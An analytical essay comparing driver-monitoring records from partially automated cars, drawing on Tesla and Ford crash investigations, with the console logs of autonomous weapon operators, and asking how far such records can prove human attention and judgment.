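# What driver attention logs can teach about recording the judgment of weapon operators

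## What a driver log and a weapon operator log are meant to prove

Many new cars have partial automation, which means they can steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road. The driver has to catch the car's mistakes, so most of these cars have a driver monitoring system. It uses sensors and software to infer whether the driver is supervising, warns a driver who seems not to be, and sometimes stores data. After a crash, investigators and lawyers use the stored data to argue over whether the driver was supervising the car.

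Armed forces have a related problem with weapons that can find, choose or attack targets with some independence. The United States and many other governments hold that people must keep some judgment or control over the force these weapons use. When an attack goes wrong, people will want to know whether the operator exercised any, and the console may have a record of clicks, screens and times. Carmakers and crash investigators have worked with this kind of evidence for about a decade, and their experience gives some idea of how much an operator's log could prove.

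### What partial automation leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the steering and speed control, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, controls both and is called partial automation. The driver must still constantly watch for hazards and respond to them, because the system may fail without warning. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, but it is still Level 2 because they must keep watching the road.

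At Level 3, the system does all of the driving in limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. This includes watching the road, so the driver may look away until the system signals a takeover. The driver must then resume control within a short time. Within its limits, a Level 4 system does not need the driver to take over and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system would be able to drive anywhere a person could.

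A reader therefore has to know what a person's job was before treating a log as proof that they did it. A record of a driver reading for four minutes is evidence of a lapse at Level 2, but at Level 3 it may show nothing improper. The entries that matter at Level 3 are the time of the takeover request and what the driver did next.

### From sensor to stored record

Driver monitoring has four steps: sense, classify, alert and store. First, a sensor in the steering system measures steering torque, the turning force that the driver's hands apply to the wheel, or a camera films the driver's face. Software then classifies the torque reading as "hands on" or "hands off", or assigns the image of the face to a gaze zone, a region such as the windshield or the center screen. This classification depends on thresholds that engineers choose for how much torque counts as "hands on" and how many seconds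 of looking away are too many.

If the driver stays in the wrong category for long enough, the car typically flashes a message, then adds a sound. Some designs finally slow the car or turn off the feature for the rest of the trip. In the last step, storage, an event data recorder saves vehicle data from the seconds around a crash, and some manufacturers collect more data over a mobile connection. The data a car keeps varies considerably by manufacturer.

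The alert is meant to change what the driver does in the next few seconds, and it can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often. A false alarm briefly annoys the driver, and if the system misses a lapse, it may catch the same lapse two seconds later. Using the same signal as proof after the event is harder, because an investigator needs to know about one particular moment and cannot measure it again.

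Suppose a car stored "hands on, no alert" for the ten seconds before a crash. The entry shows that the torque on the steering wheel met the threshold, but not that the driver was looking at the road, or even that the force came from a hand. If the car discarded the raw signal, no one can check whether a stricter threshold would have given a different result. To serve as proof, a record needs the raw measurements, the software version and a reliable clock, but an alert can work well without storing any of them. Similarly, a weapon console could be good at keeping operators alert and still leave poor evidence about any single attack.

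### Three roles for a weapon operator

The phrase "autonomous weapon" covers machines that leave very different tasks to people. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Some precision-guided munitions move and trigger themselves, but a person picks the target. In contrast, the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but has no autonomy in the other three functions. Targeting matters most for a question about judgment, and an operator can have one of three roles in it.

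An operator may approve each attack. The system can search for, identify and recommend targets, but it uses no force until the operator confirms. An operator may instead supervise a system that attacks unless the operator stops it. Air defense against incoming missiles can work this way, because there may be only seconds to act. Or the operator may activate a weapon in advance, setting the area, period and type of target, and the weapon finds a particular target later. Some loitering munitions operate like this, circling over an area until they detect an enemy radar.

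American policy draws similar lines, based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A "semi-autonomous" weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An "operator-supervised" weapon selects its own targets, but the operator can halt it. People routinely mix these terms up in practice, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The confusion matters for records because the roles leave different traces. Approval requires an act for every attack, but a veto requires one only when the operator refuses, so a supervisor who thought hard and let an attack proceed may leave the same log as one who had fallen asleep. Activation in advance leaves planning documents and settings, possibly hours old, and perhaps nothing from the time of the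 attack.

Partial automation in cars most resembles the veto role, since the machine carries on unless a person intervenes. Approval has only a minor counterpart in driving, where some cars suggest a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it. Activation in advance looks more like Level 3 or Level 4 automation. Firlej and Taeihagh cite a provision of the 2012 American policy that a weapon should break off or ask for further input if it cannot complete an attack as its operator intended, which is quite close to a takeover request. Driver logs therefore seem most informative about operators who supervise with a veto, and less so about those in the other two roles.

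### The standards a weapon record would have to meet

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The current wording, at least as published, comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which took effect on January 25 of that year. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of War (as the department now calls itself), the directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. People who authorize, direct or operate the weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

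The requirement about judgment applies to a weapon's design. A weapon can meet it by giving operators the opportunity to judge, even if a particular operator doesn't take it. A log of one attack is more directly relevant to the duty of care, which falls on people. A draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 could change this. It would oblige the department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate levels of judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department would find that duty much harder to meet without evidence that personnel had exercised judgment.

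The directive's 2023 wording may no longer be in force. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The 90 days ended in early September.

American officials prefer "judgment" to "control" because, according to Firlej and Taeihagh, "control" could suggest that a weapon must depend on constant human input. They quote the US delegation to the United Nations expert group on these weapons. The delegation argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon, but would exercise "little, if any, judgment" if they were "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes". It added that people can also implement their judgment through automation.

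This remark raises two problems for logs. A log can contain a complete record of approvals, each with a name and a time, even if the operator judged nothing. A commander may also exercise a good deal of judgment in deciding where and when to release a weapon, yet leave no trace of it on the console during the attack.

Outside the United States, the more common standard is meaningful human control. Article 36, a British organization that works on weapons policy, introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. Under this standard, people must understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to be held responsible for it. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) considers the phrase more precise than "judgment" because it refers to critical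 decisions about lethal force and specifies the quality of the control. Puscas also notes that it left practical and legal questions open, including what rules follow from it. States still disagree about whether control should rest mainly with the operator or be spread over a weapon's whole life cycle.

Puscas sets out three ways of exercising control that are now widely cited in the UN talks: limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on where people use it; and human interaction with it during use. Only the last produces evidence that resembles a driver log. An operator's console record could be blank or damning even if the first two kinds of control were working well, and a good record would not show whether someone had set the limits carelessly.

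Governments could have settled some of this in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a rulebook. On November 21 the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

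*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text of the Geneva decision was cut back overnight. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticized the result, but news reports support the account on the main point. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional. The existing law of war still applies to these weapons, but the Geneva decision adds no agreed test of human judgment, so it gives armed forces no common standard for what an operator's record should prove.

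### Four claims a record can support

Firlej and Taeihagh have already compared cars and weapons, to find out what the US government meant by human control in each field. The defense department insisted on human judgment, while a 2018 transportation policy document, AV 3.0, no longer assumed that a vehicle needed a human driver. They derived two types of control from public documents dated 2012 to 2018. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a person, such as whether an operator can override it, and indirect control concerns how far people can trust the system's performance. An operator's log is evidence about direct control, and test results are evidence about indirect control. Their study covers what the rules call for, not how operators behave under them.

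Puscas draws on vehicle automation for lessons about controllability and the design of weapon interfaces. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It compares Tesla Autopilot incidents with accidents involving Boeing and Airbus and incidents in Army and Navy air defense. These comparisons give good reason to think that people supervising cars and people supervising weapons run into some of the same difficulties, but they don't establish whether the same records can prove that a person overcame them.

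Someone might use a log to support any of four claims. These claims form a scale, which is an analytical tool that does not appear in road safety law or weapons policy.

| Claim about the person | Example from a car | Example from a weapon console |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A seat sensor detects someone in the driver's seat. | An operator's login is active when the attack begins. |
| Attended | An eye tracker places the driver's gaze on the road ahead. | An eye tracker places the operator's gaze on the image of the target. |
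| Understood | The driver brakes for a stopped truck that the car has failed to detect. | The operator marks as an ambulance a vehicle that the system has labeled a military truck. |
| Judged | The driver switches the automation off before roadworks, having decided that it is unsafe to use there. | The operator holds back a recommended attack because people have entered the area, and approves it once they have left. |

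Sensors can measure the first two fairly directly, although each measurement is a proxy. Someone else may be using the login, and a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it. The evidence for understanding and judgment in each example is that the person did something that fitted the situation and that the machine had not prompted. People rarely do this when the automation works well. On an uneventful drive, the driver should mostly let the car continue, and an operator who agrees with a sound recommendation clicks to approve it. In both cases, the log looks the same whether or not the person was thinking.

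A weapon operator log also has to support claims further up the scale than a driver log does. A driver who sees a stopped truck and understands that the car is not going to brake has little left to decide. An operator who understands the picture on the screen must still form a reasoned view of whether the attack should go ahead, and be able to act on it. A driver log that supports the first three claims comes close to settling whether the driver was supervising, but the same evidence about an operator leaves open the central question of whether the operator formed such a view and could act on it.

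The claims also don't always build on one another. An operator who activates a weapon in advance may have judged the attack carefully but be away from the console when it happens, and a log that starts by checking for presence would give that operator a score of zero.

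## Steering torque and confirmation clicks

Many carmakers have used steering torque as a sign that the driver is paying attention, but it is better evidence that someone is in the seat. A click on an approval button has a similar weakness. Both take only a small hand movement, which a person can make without thinking about the road or the target.

### How a car detects hands on the wheel

A hand that pulls slightly to one side gives the torque sensor a clear reading, while two hands resting evenly on the wheel may produce almost none. If engineers set the threshold for "hands on" very low, bumps in the road can register as hands on the wheel, but a high threshold will cause needless alerts for drivers who hold the wheel lightly.

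A reading above the threshold typically restarts a timer, and the alerts begin if the timer runs out. A driver who lets the alerts escalate too often may lose the feature for longer than one trip. A 2023 update to Tesla's Autopilot introduced a one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera was available. *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the update.

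Too much force on the wheel also causes trouble with Autopilot. A driver who turns the wheel hard enough cancels the automated steering, but the cruise control may keep running. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identified 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have done this by accident, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override. Other makers' systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering automatically. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from getting involved, even though the system treats steering force as a sign of involvement.

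Crash logs can include whether the software had detected hands on the wheel. In its letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla for weekly counts of hands-on-wheel warnings, and for the dates of every suspension, car by car. Such counts are hard to interpret. Twenty warnings in an hour might come from a driver who was on the phone, or from one who watched the road throughout with a light grip. An hour without warnings might mean the driver was paying steady attention, or was reading messages with a hand pulling on the wheel. A lower force threshold would detect more of the light grips, but no threshold can identify the driver who is reading, because that driver is still applying force to the wheel.

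### Hands on the wheel before a crash

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier accident. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes with emergency and road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

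Eleven of the crashes had more detailed data. All eleven cars detected hands on the wheel leading up to the impact, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds beforehand. Nine gave no alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all after the driver last switched Autopilot on. The agency thought the drivers may have been complying with the monitoring system as Tesla designed it.

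In a wider set of 43 crashes with detailed logs, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second. Krisher (2023), in the Associated Press report *Tesla's recall of 2 million cars relies on a fix*, takes this as a sign that they weren't paying enough attention. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a driver who glances up and grabs the wheel a second before impact also counts as "hands on". The eleven crashes are stronger evidence because the cars detected hands earlier and had rarely issued alerts.

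NHTSA's 2024 analysis covered 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before the crash, and in 59 it was five seconds or more. Of the 135 drivers whose responses they had data on, 82% did not brake or braked only in the final second. NHTSA concluded that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for being engaged.

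Investigators reached this conclusion by comparing what the drivers could have seen with what they did. The same approach might work for a weapon if the record includes how long the screen displayed information that contradicted the system's recommendation, and how the operator responded. It would be harder to apply, though, because people may still dispute what a target was, while everyone agrees after a crash that the stopped truck was a hazard.

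These figures don't measure how accurate torque sensing is overall, because a study of crashes leaves out drivers who had their hands on the wheel, saw the truck and braked in time. The evidence shows that a car can detect hands on the wheel for minutes while the driver misses something obvious, but not how often this happens.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and can only make recommendations, has objected to torque sensing for years. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB's report on two Ford crashes, lists reliance on torque and a lack of standards for driver monitoring as the two main deficiencies that its earlier investigations found in how cars kept drivers engaged. The driver in one of those earlier crashes, in Mountain View, California, had been playing a game on a phone. After investigating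 that crash, the board repeated its request that six carmakers that relied on torque alone develop something more effective. It rates five of their responses as acceptable and one as unacceptable.

*Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), by the American motoring organization AAA, gives some idea of how steering torque compares with cameras. Researchers drove four cars around a 24-mile loop of toll road in southern California, by day and by night. The Cadillac Escalade and Subaru Forester monitored the driver with an infrared camera, while the Hyundai Santa Fe and Tesla Model 3 relied on torque at the steering wheel.

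In ten-minute runs, the researchers took their hands off the wheel and looked down, or turned toward the center console. The two cars with cameras warned them about 50 seconds sooner on average than the two that relied on the wheel. When the researchers actively tried to defeat the monitoring in other runs, the cars that relied on the wheel allowed more than five minutes of simulated inattention on average, and the cars with cameras allowed more than two.

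A torque sensor should have easily detected the hands-off runs, so much of the 50-second gap probably comes from the timers Hyundai and Tesla chose rather than from any limit of the sensor. The test used two cars of each type, and AAA's own staff played the distracted drivers, so it can't give a general error rate for either technology. But it does show that in the slower cars, a "no alert" entry could cover most of a minute with nobody's hands on the wheel.

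### Tesla's recall and the unfinished inquiry

On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall to update the software in 2,031,220 cars in the United States. The company accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The update enlarged alert text in some models and made monitoring stricter just after a driver switched Autopilot on and near traffic controls off the highway. It also added the one-week suspension and an optional, simpler way to turn Autopilot on.

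Krisher reported that the warnings still relied heavily on torque, although Tesla said in its release notes that a cabin camera could now help to judge attention. Older Teslas had no such camera, and the cameras in other Teslas worked poorly at night. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who was due to testify against Tesla in a lawsuit, called torque "a poor measure of attention".

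NHTSA closed its original investigation because of the recall, and on April 25, 2024 it opened a new one into whether the fix worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) gives the reasons, which include 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. That count does not show whether crashes became rarer, because it doesn't account for miles driven, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide. In a more informative test at the agency's research center, staff covered the cabin camera and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The recall may therefore not have shortened the time before the first reminder for drivers without a usable camera.

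NHTSA seems never to have published a conclusion to the inquiry. In a memo that appears to be the latest document in the public file, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until August 28 of that year to finish answering questions. The agency has gone further with a separate investigation into Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, which it upgraded in March 2026 and expanded to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Tesla dropped Autopilot in the United States in January 2026, a month after a California judge ruled that the name was misleading, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

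NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the recalled cars as remedied, or almost 99%. A car counts as remedied once it has received the software, and the agency has not determined whether drivers of these cars now pay more attention.

### Evasion, minimal compliance and weaker settings

Proxy gaming means improving a measurement without improving what it stands for. This can happen with steering torque in several ways, which need different responses.

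In deliberate evasion, a driver tries to fool the sensor, as AAA's researchers did in their test. According to the NTSB, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, now checks how well cars resist this when it rates their partial automation. Evasion puts a false entry in the log, but if investigators find out how the driver did it, the method is good evidence of intent.

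In learned minimal compliance, a message appears, the driver tugs the wheel, and the message goes away. The driver isn't deceiving anyone, but after enough repetitions the tug may become a response to the message rather than to the road, and the driver may learn roughly when to expect the next one. Fewer warnings escalate, so the record improves even though the driver's attention stays the same or gets worse.

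The emergency-scene crashes fit this pattern, but they would also fit drivers whose minds wandered while their hands rested normally on the wheel. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same drivers for weeks and compare their responses to reminders with where they were looking. Road studies that the NTSB reviews found that drivers handled phones and screens more, and looked away for longer, with partial automation than without it. This is good evidence that drivers pay less attention, but it doesn't establish that they have learned the timing of the reminders.

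The manufacturer can also weaken the proxy by changing a threshold or a timer, so that "no alert" means less even if the driver behaves exactly as before. In *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, Bishop (2023) reported that a Twitter user suggested drivers who had covered more than 10,000 miles with Full Self-Driving shouldn't have to receive hands-on-wheel alerts. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed and said an update was coming.

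In its letter, NHTSA wrote that Tesla also changed the sensitivity of one of the new checks after the 2023 recall, but did not specify whether the check became stricter or looser. Loosening a check can be reasonable, since drivers who get many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. But if the number of warnings falls over a year, drivers may be driving better, they may have become practiced at tugging the wheel, or the setting may have changed. Investigators can't tell which without knowing the settings that applied on each day. They would have the same problem with a weapon console if a contractor or a headquarters removed a confirmation step.

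### Buttons, switches and typed reasons

There is much less published evidence about how weapon operators respond to such controls, and the closest warning comes from medicine. In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, compares human approval in military AI to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. The machine often halted with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press "P" to proceed. Because the errors rarely meant anything, operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Software flaws led to six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. In one, the operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

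Even a complete and accurate log of those keystrokes would have been no evidence that anyone had checked the dose. The comparison is limited because a Therac-25 operator had only a cryptic message to go on, while a weapon operator may have video, maps and time to ask a question. Operators seem most likely to confirm out of habit when the machine is usually right and the screen shows little that could change their minds.

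A logged approval shows that someone pressed the button while a particular login was active. Its timing is better evidence that the operator didn't review the material than that they did. An operator who approves a recommendation one second after a page of text and a video clip appear can't have read the text or watched the clip, but one who takes two minutes may have been thinking about it or doing something else.

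A held switch, which the operator must keep pressing for an attack to continue, is the nearest equivalent to steering torque. It is useful for an operator in the veto role, who might otherwise leave no trace when letting an attack proceed. The record would show that a hand was on the switch and that letting go would have stopped the attack, but not that the operator was looking at the screen. A slip of the hand could also stop an air defense system at a bad moment, much as an accidental tug cancels Autopilot's steering.

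An investigator can check a typed reason such as "Two armed men entered at 14:10" against the video, but "valid military target" would fit almost any attack. Operators in a hurry are likely to reuse wording that was accepted last time or copy the system's own explanation. Even a detailed reason might be one the operator thought of after deciding. The most convincing entry would be a relevant fact that the operator found independently, because it could not have been copied from the system's recommendation.

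### A 30-second minimum review

If an armed force responds to reports of very fast target approvals by setting a minimum review time, its logs may count waiting as review. Suppose it locks the approval button for 30 seconds after each recommendation appears but lets operators refuse at once. During a shift, one operator approves 40 recommendations, each after 31 seconds. The operator looks at each one for eight seconds and then waits for the button to unlock. The log shows 20 minutes and 40 seconds of review, but the operator spent only 5 minutes and 20 seconds reviewing and the other 15 minutes and 20 seconds waiting.

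Without the rule, the log would have contained 40 approvals at about eight seconds each, and a commander might have asked why they were so quick. With the rule, a careful colleague who needs 25 seconds for a simple case also clicks at 31 seconds, so the two operators' records look identical.

The log would still give some evidence of whether operators reviewed their cases. If approval times cluster just above 30 seconds for easy and hard cases alike, many operators are probably just waiting for the 30 seconds to pass. If times rise with the difficulty of the case, that suggests real review. Neither pattern establishes what happened in a single attack. It would help to record when the operator opened a map or replayed a video, though these records might stop being useful if the unit began scoring operators on how many maps they open.

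The rule might still improve decisions. An operator who has to wait 22 seconds may look at the picture again and notice a child. So a minimum review time could make attacks somewhat safer while making the log worse as evidence, and a force that adopts one should decide whether it wants safer attacks or better evidence.

### Orders, quotas and unit culture

A quota can push an operator to skip careful review without anyone ordering it. Suppose the unit in the example must process 90 recommendations an hour, an average of 40 seconds each. A hard case that needs three minutes takes 140 seconds longer than that. With a 30-second minimum, the operator can save only ten seconds on any other case, so catching up means rushing 14 of them. The log would show that every review met the minimum, but it might not record the quota that led the operator to rush.

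Orders can have a similar effect. If a commander tells operators that intelligence staff have already verified the targets, an operator may reasonably see the click as a formality. The console can add to the pressure if approving a target takes one click but refusing requires a written explanation and a call to a superior. New operators will also learn from experienced ones which phrases to put in the reason box. An auditor could then find every box filled in and every waiting period observed in a unit where hardly anyone reviews the targets.

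It's hard to say whether operators would behave better or worse than drivers. Drivers who ignore the road risk their own lives, and many evidently do it anyway. An operator far from the target usually doesn't share the danger of a wrong approval. However, armed forces select and train their operators, and can punish them. This may lead operators to review more carefully, but if superiors look only at the log, operators may just make the log look better.

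### Checks that habit cannot satisfy

One response is to combine signals. The NTSB considers Ford's use of both torque and gaze an improvement on torque alone, even after the two crashes. Combining signals helps most when they fail for different reasons. A login, a click and a held switch all depend on the same hand, so recording all three adds little to recording one. A record of what the operator looked up before clicking would add more.

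The console could also display varied questions at irregular intervals, such as how many people are near the building or what has changed since the recommendation appeared. An operator can't answer these by reflex. But a correct answer proves only that the operator found that particular detail. A badly timed question could also distract them from something more important, and in missile defense there may be no time for questions.

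To avoid interrupting anyone, a second officer could review a random sample of cases afterwards, without seeing what the first operator decided. If the officer checks 5% of approvals and an operator has approved 100 attacks without looking, the sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. The review may still not expose the problem, because an operator who approves everything will agree with the reviewer whenever the recommendation was sound. Over many cases, a commander could learn a good deal about an operator's habits from the disagreements. But any one attack has only a 5% chance of being checked, so an inquiry into that attack will usually have no second review to use.

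## Eye tracking in cars and at weapon consoles

A camera aimed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention than steering torque does, because it records where the driver is looking. But in two fatal crashes in 2024, Ford's camera system classified the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before impact, and neither driver braked or steered. The NTSB recovered the gaze data from both cars and found a different weakness in each case.

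An eye tracker at a weapon console could have the same weaknesses as one in a car. It has one advantage, because the console can store exactly what was on the screen where the operator was looking.

### From a face to a verdict

Camera monitoring has been slow to spread beyond luxury cars, according to *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), a paper by Seeing Machines, which makes such systems. The software first finds the driver's face in the image and estimates which way the head is turned from the position of features such as the nose and the corners of the eyes. It then finds the pupils and uses them with the head direction to estimate the driver's line of sight. Finally, it extends that line into a model of the car's interior to determine which gaze zone it hits.

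A driver's head and eyes don't always move together. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, calls a look that involves turning the head an "owl" movement, and one made mainly with the eyes a "lizard" movement. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) treats a system as degraded if it can still track the head but not the eyes. Such a system would detect a driver turning toward a passenger, but not one who faces forward and glances down at a phone.

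Each of the two Fords, both 2022 Mustang Mach-Es, had its camera on top of the steering column. The gaze zones included the windshield, the instruments, the center screen, the side windows and the footwells. Only looking at the windshield counted as attentive, so the software classified a driver checking a side window before a lane change as "off road".

The car alerted the driver after five seconds of continuous looking away. If the driver was looking at the instruments, a message appeared there, and a chime followed three seconds later if the driver still hadn't looked up. If the driver was looking anywhere else, the message and chime came together. The alerts then became more urgent, and finally the car slowed to about 6 mph or stopped. But the five-second timer restarted whenever the system detected a look at the windshield, even in a single 0.2-second observation.

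Each step discards some information. The image might show a driver frowning at a map, but the gaze zone is only "center screen", and the verdict can still be "attentive" if the driver looked only briefly.

### The San Antonio crash

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E was traveling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation. A Honda had stopped in the center lane. The road was straight and lit, and the NTSB calculated that the Honda was in a clear line of sight for about 12 seconds. The Ford hit the Honda without slowing and killed its driver.

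The monitoring system had saved the last five seconds of gaze data, at five readings a second. The table shows the sequence of looks that the NTSB reported and adds two running counts, Ford's timer and the total time the driver had spent looking away.

| Where the driver looked | Length of look (seconds) | Timer at end of look (seconds) | Total time away (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center screen | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
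| Road | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Center screen | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Center screen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Road | 0.2 | 0 | 4.0 |

The first timer value assumes that the driver had looked at the road just before the log began. He spent four of the five seconds looking at the center screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. (Another passage of the NTSB's report says he looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total, but that is the length of his longest single glance.) The timer never came near five seconds, so the system gave no alert. It recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

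That confidence score applies to the software's assessment of the gaze pattern and is not the probability that the driver knew what was ahead. The system may have tracked his eyes accurately throughout, and the error was in the rule for judging attention from his glances. Under that rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for an hour without an alert, even though he was looking elsewhere 96% of the time.

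Each of his three looks at the screen stayed under the two-second limit that NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for designing in-car devices. But in a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked at something inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard, and crashed more often. They took 1.5 seconds on average after looks shorter than 1.1 seconds, and none crashed.

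The car also saved one photograph, from two seconds before impact, in which the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. According to the glance log, the car took it in the middle of his 1.6-second look at the center screen, when his eyelids would naturally have been lowered. Without the log, the photograph might suggest that he was falling asleep. The driver later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road", though he conceded that he might have glanced at the screen.

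### Would a stricter rule have caught it?

Data the car had sent to Ford over a mobile connection go further back and include alerts at 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert means the driver had been looking away for five seconds, or eight if looking at the instruments. The NTSB added these periods to the four seconds in the detailed log and estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

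The total looks right, but the 30-second window seems too short. An alert 29 seconds before impact came at the end of a look away that had begun 34 or 37 seconds before impact, so only about one second of it falls within the window. The recorded looks away in those 30 seconds therefore add up to about 10 to 13 seconds. The true figure may well be higher, because the data don't show every glance between the alerts.

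Euro NCAP counts a driver as distracted if he looks away from the road for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period. According to the NTSB, only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The driver was far over the limit by the NTSB's estimate, but he may only just have reached it by the narrower count.

The outcome depends even more on what he did between the recorded looks. If he never watched the road for a full two seconds, he would have reached the limit no later than eight seconds before impact, at about the time of Ford's second alert. He would then have stayed "distracted" until the crash, because his final glances at the road were far too short to reset the count. But if he responded to that alert by watching the road for two seconds, the count would have restarted and reached only four by the time of impact. He had time for such a look, since the detailed log began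 three seconds after the alert.

A five-second log is too short to test Euro NCAP's 30-second rule, so it isn't certain that the rule would have produced a different verdict. The rule is clearly better at detecting repeated short looks, but the NTSB says only that Ford's failure to count them "may have been a factor".

The choice of ten seconds is also partly a matter of judgment. In a conference paper on the Euro NCAP protocol, Palao writes that the link to crash risk is best understood for a single long look away from the road. Palao adds that splitting attention between the road and another task also raises the risk "at some point", but this phrase does not specify the point.

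### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit a stopped car in a work zone in Philadelphia at about 72 mph. Two people died. The driver had received an alert for looking away 26 seconds before the crash, but for the last five seconds the system recorded her gaze as continuously on the windshield and classed her as attentive, this time with high confidence.

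The system's photograph from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with both eyes open. It also shows her left hand around the edge of a dark, rectangular object, which the NTSB thought was probably a phone resting at the top of the steering wheel.

To test how the system would classify this, investigators put a man in a similar Mach-E and matched the driver's seating and arm positions. They asked him to look at a phone held upright or sideways, and at markers on and just below the windshield. Whenever he looked at the phone, in either position, the system recorded "Front Windshield". When he looked at a marker on top of the steering wheel without the phone, the system correctly recorded "Instruments".

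An estimated line of sight shows which direction a driver is looking, but not how far away the object is. A phone held above the wheel lies in the same direction as part of the road, and the camera faced the driver, so it couldn't capture what was between the wheel and the windshield. The car needed some way to detect the phone, because a more accurate estimate of the angle would not have distinguished a look at the phone from a look at the road.

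The reconstruction used one person and one car, which is enough to show that this mistake can happen, but not that the driver was looking at her phone. Phone records showed no call or text at the time, though investigators could not examine the phone itself for other use. She may have had her eyes on the road but been impaired, which Ford's system isn't designed to detect. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, and Pennsylvania's legal limit is 0.08.

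Her failure to react is also weaker evidence of inattention than the San Antonio driver's. At her speed she could have seen the stopped car for about five seconds at most, and another car that swerved around it may have blocked her view for part of that time.

### What new cars in Europe must detect

Since July 2026, all new cars in the European Union have had to include a system that warns distracted drivers. The technical requirements, set out in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), mainly concern looking down. If a driver's gaze stays in a zone that begins 30 degrees below eye level, the car must give a warning after 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h (31 mph) or more, or after six seconds at 20 km/h (12 mph) or more. In difficult conditions, the manufacturer may add up to 1.5 seconds.

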